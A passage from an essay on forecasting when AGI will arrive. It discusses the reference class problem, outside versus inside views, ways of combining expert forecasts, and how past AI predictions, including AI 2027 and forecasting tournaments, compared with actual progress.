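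METR's time horizon provides only some of those reasons. A model with a one-month horizon would complete half of the well-specified, month-long tasks it is given. Many jobs require much greater reliability, and many of those consist mostly of working out what needs doing. If the commenter fergusq is right that language models can't notice what they don't know and learn it efficiently, the horizon could keep doubling for some time while that weakness remains.

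Revenue is more relevant if we follow Mathers and define AGI by whether AI could substitute for human labor in a world without regulatory barriers. But companies also pay for tools that make their workers more productive without replacing them. Craig Green, another commenter on Schubert's post, thought that current kinds of AI could drive substantial economic growth while technical problems held up AGI. JoshYou wrote that the revenue figures don't prove that transformative AI is imminent, but they show that language models will be bigger than the internet or smartphones unless there is a catastrophe or a global ban.

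Skeptics should still change their minds somewhat in response to the trends. If benchmarks and revenue had stalled in 2023, skeptics would have counted that in their favor, so they must count continued growth against themselves. How much depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose that growth on this scale had a 90% chance if AGI was coming by 2036. A skeptic who always thought that narrow AI would be very successful might have given such growth a one in three chance even if AGI was much further off. The Bayes factor is then 2.7, which raises Davidson's 4.6% probability of AGI by 2036 to about 12%. For a skeptic who expected language models to stall and gave this growth only a 5% chance, the Bayes factor is 18, which raises the probability to about 46%.

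## The case that neither side starts with a default

A skeptic can start from 70 years without AGI, and someone with short timelines can start from seven years of rapid progress. Both are following the record, but they reach different forecasts because they count different things. Nothing in either record shows that it is the right one to use. On this view, neither side holds the default, and anyone who cites a record has to justify choosing it.

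### One case in many classes

Every event belongs to many classes, and the same outcome may be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn described it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later named it.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten attendees were Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three attendees were Canadian, and 2 of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

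These figures clear Alfred. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the two groups would not have to overlap, and the puzzle would remain.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That doesn't help with Alfred, because neither scouts nor Canadians are a subset of the other, and he is the only Canadian scout. AGI forecasters have much the same problem, because the narrowest class is attempts to build AGI, and the only attempt so far is unfinished.

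Adopting a different theory of probability doesn't avoid the reference class problem, as Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. If a probability is a frequency, we have to say in which class. If it is a degree of belief, we have to decide which facts should constrain it, a point *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also makes. So a forecaster who cites a base rate has already made a judgment about the case, even if the rest of the forecast is arithmetic.

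### Three records for one forecast

A skeptic might place the forecast that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 among earlier predictions of human-level AI. If the skeptic found, say, 20 of these whose dates had passed, all of them wrong, Laplace's sunrise rule would give the next prediction a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or about 4.5%.

Someone else might place AGI among ambitious research goals and major technologies, as Davidson did. His calendar-year calculation, updated to 2026, gives 2.9%.

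A third class comes from the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He divided two million years of economic history into *growth modes*, periods in which world output doubled at a steady rate. In one version of his model, output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters, every 860 years among farmers and every 15 years under modern industry. A brief mode before industry had a doubling time of 58 years. He then assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes had. The next mode would begin in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode he used. When he used the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, he got 2162.

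No new mode began in 1963. One of the three remaining dates falls before the end of 2036, so a forecaster who gives them equal weight and assumes that only AGI could start a new mode gets a probability of one in three.

| Reference class | Record | Chance by the end of 2036 | Bayes factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of human-level AI | 20 failures (invented) | 4.5% | 21 |
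| Ambitious research goals | Davidson's prior, by calendar year | 2.9% | 34 |
| Growth modes | Hanson's three remaining dates | 33% | 2 |

The forecast and the available evidence about current AI systems are the same in every row, but the burden of proof on someone arguing for even odds is 17 times heavier with Davidson's reference class than with Hanson's.

All three records are weaker evidence than they look. The 20 predictions failed for a single reason, that nobody had built AGI by 2026, so they are closer to one observation than to 20. We can learn something from them about the people who make such predictions, but any technology that takes a long time to arrive will have many failed forecasts before it does. For example, everyone who predicted powered flight by 1900 was wrong, even though the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

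Hanson's reference class has very few members, and the forecast depends heavily on how he modeled them. He found the 58-year mode hard to interpret because it seemed to be there mainly to make the curve fit, and he preferred a model that leaves it out. Counting doublings in that model put the next mode in 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The model also implied that output would double about every two weeks in the next mode.

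Hanson's other writing from 1998 shows how much his estimated date for the change can vary. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, dated June 1, he reasoned from the supply of investment and put the change roughly a century and a half away. Four days later, he announced the growth-mode analysis in a message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends* and suggested the change might come within 50 years or so. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, he claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

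The data also limit what anyone can learn from the fit. Hanson had 54 data points, and the oldest are guesses about prehistoric populations. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, who had published a statistical model of this history, warned that every curve fits if the modeler doesn't specify how the errors behave. The commenter wasn't sure that mathematics added much to verbal argument when the data were this bad.

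### Reference class tennis

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) uses "reference class tennis" to describe disputes in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. A LessWrong user named taw had dismissed the idea of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw claimed had never come true. Hanson put the same idea among his growth modes and expected a large change. Yudkowsky replied that if he had to play, he would choose the class of huge changes in how things get designed, which also includes the origin of life and the point at which human designers took over from evolution. On that basis, people who expect business as usual will look absurdly cautious.

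He complains that we only learn which reference class was right afterward. If one AI system rapidly improves itself, people will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up instead, they will compare that to the invention of farming. If nothing happens, they will compare the forecast to a failed prophecy.

The same thing happens outside AI. In the comments, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether aliens who picked up our broadcasts would be friendly. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't extrapolate a trend of such contacts growing more peaceful as technology advances, and so predict very peaceful aliens.

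#### When a class is good enough

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for homework. In his example, a student plans to finish an assignment 8 days early. The last three times, the student planned to finish 10, 9 and 10 days early and finished 1, 1 and 2 days early. Anyone can predict that the student will finish about a day early, and offer to bet on it if the student insists that this time is different.

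He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. There must be many past cases shaped by similar forces, and the new case must resemble them at least as much as they resemble one another. In his view, experiments on students support outside views only where these conditions hold. Someone who applies the results to self-improving AI assumes they carry over to a very different kind of problem.

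The similarity condition isn't enough by itself, because a class whose members differ greatly from each other meets it easily. Animal brains and factories have so little in common that AGI is arguably at least as similar to each of them as they are to each other. Hanson's class therefore comes closer to meeting this condition than one would expect, but it badly fails the other two because it has only a few cases, each with different causes.

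Even in the easiest cases, deciding which past cases are similar takes judgment. Someone predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping has to decide whether to count the years before they had children. A good reference class also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The Canadian students in Buehler's experiments would have done worse if they had simply used their own record as the forecast.

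#### Whether citing a class ends the argument

Yudkowsky was most annoyed by the suggestion that the discussion should stop once someone had found a reference class. Hanson had written that people reject outside views partly to show off their inside knowledge, and that we should expect "excuses" for treating the next great change as an exception. Hanson thought it unfair to describe this as halting the conversation, since he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. Another commenter pointed out that predicting that someone's evidence will be poor is different from refusing to hear it.

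That seems right, but it means Hanson can't use the prediction as an argument. If he expects a detailed model of AI to be unreliable, he can give it little weight after looking at it, but he still has to say what is wrong with it or why models of that kind usually fail.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* wanted to reverse the burden and have whoever attacks an inside view start by showing that it is biased. The commenter argued that the inside view is reasoning from all the evidence, and that the only excuse for ignoring some of it is that human minds are flawed. This goes too far, because there is good evidence that people planning their own work are too optimistic, and critics don't have to prove that again for each new project. But the observers in Buehler's fifth study were too pessimistic about other people's work, so a critic can't assume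 that someone who is only watching the AI companies is too optimistic.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing on what to do next. Hanson suggested discussing each side's concepts, including how reliable they are and how well they have worked for others. He thought the two views differ in degree, with outside views tending to use surface features of known value and inside views using deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without labels and asking how much they reveal about the new one. For Hanson's reference class, the list would include the number of hunters doubling every 230,000 years, and it is hard to see what that implies about software.

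Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and make "weak, vague predictions", such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. He needs no reference class for this prediction, but only because it has no date. Anyone who forecasts AGI by 2030 has to argue for how fast progress will be, and such arguments nearly always rely on some record of how fast things have gone in the past.

#### The reply from forecasting tournaments

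Defenders of outside views reply that the choice of comparison class is just as open in forecasting tournaments. A question about whether a country will have a coup could draw on that country's history, its region, or other governments of the same kind. Forecasters have to choose among these by intuition, yet those who used comparison classes in the Good Judgment Project tended to do better. So people can evidently choose classes well enough for the method to be useful.

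The reply is a good answer to the view that reference classes are worthless whenever there is more than one. However, Roth and Tolbert give a reason it might not extend to AGI. They distinguish predictions about a single case from predictions about many cases at once. Suppose two hospital models disagree about 1,000 patients, one giving each a 30% chance of returning within 12 weeks and the other 10%. If 290 return, the second model was wrong about that group and the hospital can correct it. Two models therefore can't keep disagreeing about a large share of patients while fitting the data equally well. There is no such test for a single patient, so both forecasts may remain defensible.

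Tournament forecasters answer hundreds of questions and find out within months how they did, so they can learn which kinds of reference class to trust. AGI is a single case, so forecasters can't learn from repeated results in the same way. They can practice on short-term questions about AI, such as next year's benchmark scores, but success on these won't show whether growth modes or failed predictions are the better reference class for AGI itself.

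### What someone who cites a class should explain

These arguments also give anyone who cites a reference class the burden of explaining why they chose it over the obvious alternatives. Without that explanation, a base rate is an incomplete argument, because choosing a different class can change the required Bayes factor from 34 to 2. A good explanation identifies something that the past cases share with the new one and that plausibly affects the outcome. For example, failed research programs share with AGI the difficulty of an unsolved technical problem, while failed religious prophecies share mainly the size of the claim.

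Forecasters who cite a track record should also say how many cases it includes. taw claims a success rate of 0%, but a record without any successes supports very different forecasts depending on its length. Laplace's rule gives the next case a 20% chance of success after three failures and 4.5% after 20. It takes 99 failures to bring the chance below 1%, and they have to be reasonably independent, which failed predictions of the same event are not.

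Finally, they should disclose whether they picked the class before they knew what forecast it would produce. Suppose there are ten plausible classes, and each independently has a 30% chance of making AGI look far off if it is near and a 60% chance if it is far off. If someone picks one class blindly and it makes AGI look far off, that result has a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of AGI being far off. But someone who searches all ten for a class that makes AGI look far off will find at least one 97% of the time if AGI is near and practically always if it is far off. The result they report therefore has a Bayes factor of about 1.03, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

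Hardly anyone in the AI debate can choose a reference class blindly, because most participants already have an opinion about timelines. The best substitute is to report every class one considered, including those that give inconvenient answers. Davidson did something like this by using several classes and giving a range. People who cite trends should report their alternatives too, since they choose which measure to extend and where to start it.

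### What people mean by an outside view

Many people who claim an outside view don't have a reference class. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, drew on his memory of hundreds of conversations to list what people called outside and inside views. Two years earlier he had recommended that people use outside views far more, but he now thought the term was doing more harm than good.

| Called an outside view | Called an inside view |
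|---|---|
| Counting outcomes in a reference class | A detailed model of how the thing works |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with a reason for choosing that one |
| Deferring to a large group, such as surveyed experts | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| A prior, even one that comes from intuition | Intuition from imagining the case in detail |
| Averaging several methods by feel | Any model at all |
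| Adjusting for a suspected bias | Expertise in the subject |
| Distrusting claims that sound weird | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines |

Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods is sometimes appropriate, but he argues that the good reputation of reference classes gets "illicitly transferred" to the rest of the first column. Studies of planning and forecasting support counting similar cases, but they don't show that people do well when they discount a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of the outside views he heard about involved a reference class.

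Adjusting for bias is a less obvious case. Someone who worries that their friends are too excited about AI might add ten years to their own timeline and call this the outside view. But they chose the ten years by intuition and probably didn't look for biases in the other direction. In the original method, the record of past cases determines the size of the correction.

Kokotajlo's essay opens with someone's claim that we must use outside views to forecast the arrival of AGI because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was exactly backwards, because outside views would work much better if AGI had arrived many times. A skeptic who makes this mistake, believing that an outside view is always available and always more respectable, will think the burden of proof falls on everyone else, even when the skeptic's own forecast is a hunch.

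Kokotajlo recommended that people permanently stop using both terms and name the method instead. A reviewer on the same page objected that this was too strong, having found the distinction extremely helpful, and thought that people misuse many good words, such as "truth" and "capitalism". In the reviewer's view, people usually avoid a word to recall what they meant by it, and can then use it again. The reviewer had also seen "taboo the outside view" become a slogan that made conversations worse, and proposed asking people what they mean instead. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his version because others had told him that the slogan helped.

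One example from the wider discussion supports the reviewer. Some people argued that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers matched an insect's processing power, so human-level AI should arrive at about the time computers match a human's. But in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that the computers of the 1970s were already roughly as intelligent as insects. He may not have meant it seriously. Still, clever people have been comparing computers to insects for decades, which is a reason to distrust the comparison, even though a handful of remarks is not a proper reference class.

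Another reader found that the methods in the first column mostly look for patterns, while those in the second look for mechanisms. This reader kept using both terms but no longer took "outside" to mean that science backed the argument. That is probably the best position, because the terms are harmless as descriptions, and the harm Kokotajlo describes comes from using them to claim that one view is the default.

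### Ord's broad timelines

If there is no special reason to start from any particular reference class or trend, one might start from the disagreement itself. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should stop trying to decide whether the short or the long timeline is right. He thinks that when experts persistently disagree, people should use a broad distribution, which spreads probability over many years.

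He argues in part that when two people are equally well informed, each will see more clearly than the other about half the time. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive within a few years must therefore think it very unlikely that any of the well-informed people who expect it later are right. These people also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no individual is well placed to judge.

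His other argument is that most serious forecasters are already uncertain. Kokotajlo is among the best-known believers in short timelines, but his 80% range for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and since then Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier. Every 80% range in Epoch AI's summary of leading forecasts from 2023 is at least 50 years wide.

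Ord's range for the arrival of transformative AI is 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

A broad distribution can still treat some dates as more likely than others. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years. Raising that to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 4, while lowering it to 2% takes a factor of about 12 in the other direction. On these numbers, the confident skeptic has the heavier burden of proof, which is the reverse of what Davidson's prior implies.

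Ord's 20% depends on which experts he listens to and how he combines their views, as well as on the breadth of his distribution. Someone who expected transformative AI around 2080, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2300, would have an even broader distribution but would give it well under a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years.

### Combining two forecasts

Suppose one expert gives AGI a 5% chance by 2036 and another gives it 60%. The simplest method is to average them, which gives 32.5%. This is the right answer for someone who thinks one of the two is reasoning correctly but has no idea which. Ord suggests much the same approach, remarking that one could do a lot worse than a mixture of the forecasts from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. A mixture averages the experts' probabilities for each year, so it covers every date that any of them takes seriously.

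Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The odds are 1 to 19 and 3 to 2, so the combined odds are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.60}{0.40}}\approx 0.281$$

Odds of 0.281 correspond to a probability of 0.281/1.281, or about 22%. Averaging makes sense if both experts are trying to weigh the same evidence and each makes random errors in how much weight they give it, because some of the errors then cancel.

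The gap between 22% and 32.5% is modest, but it grows when one expert is extremely confident. If the skeptic says 0.01% instead of 5%, the simple average falls only to 30%, while the average of log odds drops to 1.2%. Simple averaging lets a skeptic at most halve the other expert's figure, whereas averaging log odds lets a sufficiently confident skeptic bring the combined forecast as close to zero as they like. Choosing a method is therefore partly a choice about whether someone who gives an extreme probability has to justify it.

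Neither average is right if the experts have seen different evidence. Raising 5% to 60% takes a Bayes factor of 28.5. If the second expert has evidence that strong and the first hasn't heard of it, both should end up at 60% once they talk. If two experts each went from 5% to 60% on separate, independent evidence, both should be at about 98% once they share it. Most of the evidence about AI is public, so cases like this are probably uncommon, but people inside AI companies have seen systems that outsiders have not.

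#### Whether the weights bring the burden back

Equal weights are also a choice. If a forecaster gives the expert who says 60% only a fifth of the weight, the simple average is 16% and the average of log odds is 9%. If that expert gets four fifths of the weight, the averages are 49% and 43%. A skeptic who can't win the argument about AGI could try to lower the forecast by arguing that believers in short timelines deserve less weight.

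Deciding who counts as an expert is harder still, because it is another reference class problem. The three forecasters in Ord's example all specialize in AI timelines. Academic AI researchers would give more weight to doubts about current methods, and company executives would give less. It is also unclear how to count ten people who all rely on the same argument. Counting them as ten experts exaggerates the evidence, but counting them as one ignores that ten people checked the argument and believed it.

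The objection is correct that combining forecasts still requires judgment, but combining them makes the burden more even and easier to discuss. With the simple average, someone who wants to stay below 10% after hearing the 60% forecast must give it less than a 1 in 11 chance of being the right one, and can fairly be asked why. Someone who wants to stay above 50% can likewise be asked why they give the 5% forecast less than a 1 in 5 chance.

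#### The case against deferring

Yudkowsky rejects this whole approach. Kokotajlo refers readers to Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) for the case against mixing outside and inside views by intuition. The book argues against *modest epistemology*, the idea that people should rarely trust their own reasoning over the average view of others who seem at least as qualified. In his best-known example, Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money, although he had no standing to correct a central bank. The bank changed course in 2013, and he took the economy's improvement as confirmation.

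He doesn't think he could predict share prices in the same way, because investors profit by correcting any mistake they spot. Nobody at the Bank of Japan stood to gain much by being right, and outsiders who knew better couldn't profit by fixing its policy. He thinks deference makes sense where people are rewarded for accuracy and can act on what they know.

By that standard, expert opinion on AI timelines deserves limited deference. Hardly anyone will lose money or a job over a wrong forecast for 2045, and executives who are raising money have a reason to predict early success. This shows that the average may be badly wrong, but not that any particular dissenter is right, and dissenters have incentives too. Yudkowsky could name the mistake he thought the bank was making. Someone who can do the same for an AI forecast has a good reason to depart from the average, and meets the burden of proof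 by stating it. Someone who has heard both sides and can't tell where either went wrong is in the position Ord describes, and a broad distribution suits them better.

Deferring also makes forecasts less useful to everyone else. If five colleagues each move most of the way toward one prominent forecaster's estimate, a survey of all six will show near-agreement, and anyone who averages their answers will count the prominent forecaster's view several times. As a remedy, Kokotajlo's list of replacements for "outside view" includes the *independent impression*, which is what one would believe without deferring to anybody. For example, a researcher might report an independent impression of 10% for AGI by 2036 and a final estimate of 25% after taking other people's views into account. Others can then average the independent impressions without counting anyone twice, and they can see how much other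 people's views changed the researcher's estimate.

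## How past forecasts about AI turned out

Forecasters who can't agree on a starting point can still compare how accurate earlier forecasts were. If one side keeps missing in the same direction, it is fair to ask why its next forecast should be any better. Both sides of the AI debate think the track record puts the burden of proof on their opponents. Skeptics cite decades of failed predictions of human-level AI, while people with short timelines cite tests that AI passed years before most experts expected.

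These records cover different kinds of forecast. Every AGI forecast whose date has passed was too early, and none can be proved too late until AGI arrives. The same was true of forecasts of powered flight before 1903. Forecasts of test scores or revenue can miss in either direction, so they are a fairer test, though not of predictions about when AGI will arrive.

### The hype of 1956 to 1973

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many old AI predictions to their original sources to see whether past hype was a reason to discount new forecasts. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range from 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected a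 machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

These forecasts came mostly from the researchers' sense of how much work was left. Some expected chess programs to lead to general intelligence, and others expected to find out how the mind works within a few years. None extended a measured trend or counted similar cases.

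People often exaggerate the early hype about AI. The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky promises a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article may be unreliable, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald". People also like to quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even greater in other jobs, so Simon may have meant his claim literally.

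A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found more cautious forecasts than those in the famous quotations. About 27% of them expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first two groups were wrong, and the third has been right so far.

After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI was coming soon, partly because they remembered these failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that did one narrow job for a business. One of them, which helped a computer manufacturer configure its orders, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. So the common story that experts have promised human-level AI in every decade is mostly wrong. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from just three sources: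 the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

The old record is therefore closer to one episode of overconfidence than to many independent failures. Anyone who still forecasts AGI because they feel the hard part is over should explain why that feeling is more reliable now than in 1960. The record is much weaker evidence against forecasts made in other ways.

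### Recent dates that passed

Prominent people still announce early dates without saying how they chose them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a page on a small site, tracks eleven public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of those as failures. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would replace radiologists by 2021, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The one success was a forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site looks for "the loudest" predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so its one-in-five success rate is not a base rate for AI forecasts in general.

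Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, rates the heads of AI companies more favourably. He compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and judged the company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he concluded that his own figures for the end of 2026 had been too low.

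Both verdicts can be right, because a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a failure on the ledger but as a small error for Todd. Missed deadlines matter much more to someone deciding whether to plan around a particular date than to someone asking whether AGI is three years away or thirty.

Some forecasts of early AGI are still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough to check and gives it a probability of about 6%. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a widely read set of forecasts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It marks as wrong his forecast that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, and lists his forecast of AGI by 2027 as unresolved.

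#### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it contains many dated figures. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's 2025 figures and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change that the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months.

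The accuracy of AI 2027's forecasts for 2025 varied widely by measure. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of AI 2027's underlying model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

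The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors called this figure "more of an educated guess" and said it was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate for the starting point.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, which gave 58% to 66%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they didn't want that topic to dominate. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

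In a later note, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace as of July 2026 at "more like 75%". In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%. It calculated that, at 75%, AI would reach the level of an *automated coder* in mid-2027, meaning that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. By then the project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, from its calculation of the pace, so some of the improvement may come from that change. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and that its worst error concerned how much the American public would worry about AI.

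*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but the actual pace, three quarters of the predicted one, was still fast. A skeptic who expected AI to stall in 2025 would have been further off. This comparison covers only the gradual part of the scenario. Nothing from 2025 or 2026 directly tests its boldest claim, that progress will speed up enormously once AI can do AI research itself.

The authors' best guess was also later than 2027. According to a discussion in which elifland defended the choice of 2027, Kokotajlo's median when they published was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and thought it fair to depict the single most likely year. Their medians moved later during 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder forward from late 2029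 to mid-2028.

The most serious recent criticism is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam. It compares the scenario, and extensions of METR's trend, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks were far messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones AI could complete were much shorter. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either projection implied. Four months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. But skeptics had said this kind of evidence was missing, and people who extend benchmark trends to real work now have to account for it.

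### Milestones that came early

The largest record of forecasters underestimating AI progress comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were *superforecasters*, who had the best results in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to four results that AI later achieved.

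| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favor. But all four results came from the same improvement in language models, so the true factor is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result.

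Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, so this result is some evidence against that practice, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their method. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which favors such formulas.

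The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys produced similar misses. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five where the experts expected about two. Earlier models had together already solved three of them. The experts underestimated the pace of progress, but the gap of four years or more comes from only a few problems.

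Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about METR's time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate. The longest time horizon at that point was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

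Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average pace since 2019 but much slower than the recent pace. Anthropic had also announced the model two weeks before the survey began, so part of the error was failing to allow for an existing system that METR had not yet added to its chart.

#### Forecasters who expected fast progress

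People with short timelines have also underestimated AI. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the year from 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

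The survey respondents' biggest miss was revenue. They expected $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, but the total reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. They had extended an older growth rate just as growth was speeding up. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

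In one survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. If the burden of proof falls on the group with the worse record, this survey gives no reason to place it on either group.

The direction of the errors has also changed over time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected progress too soon. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper later reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that language models had improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts expected. Predictions from one survey of AI researchers erred in both directions. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI wrote simple sorting programs about five years earlier than predicted but missed the predicted dates for folding laundry and beating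 the best *Angry Birds* players.

#### One wrong number in a detailed model

Cotra's *Bio Anchors* report underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later assessment that Cotra came close on both the price of computation and how much companies would spend on it. But she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240. Her estimate came mainly from one study of an older and easier task, on which progress had been slower. She had said that algorithmic progress was her least certain input.

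In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of having bad timelines and letting them influence its funding. The error about algorithms supports part of the accusation, since it made the model's date too late under the model's own assumptions. But a median of 2052 can't be shown wrong before AGI arrives, and anyone who already counts it as a failure is assuming that AGI will come much sooner.

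### The curve that was supposed to flatten

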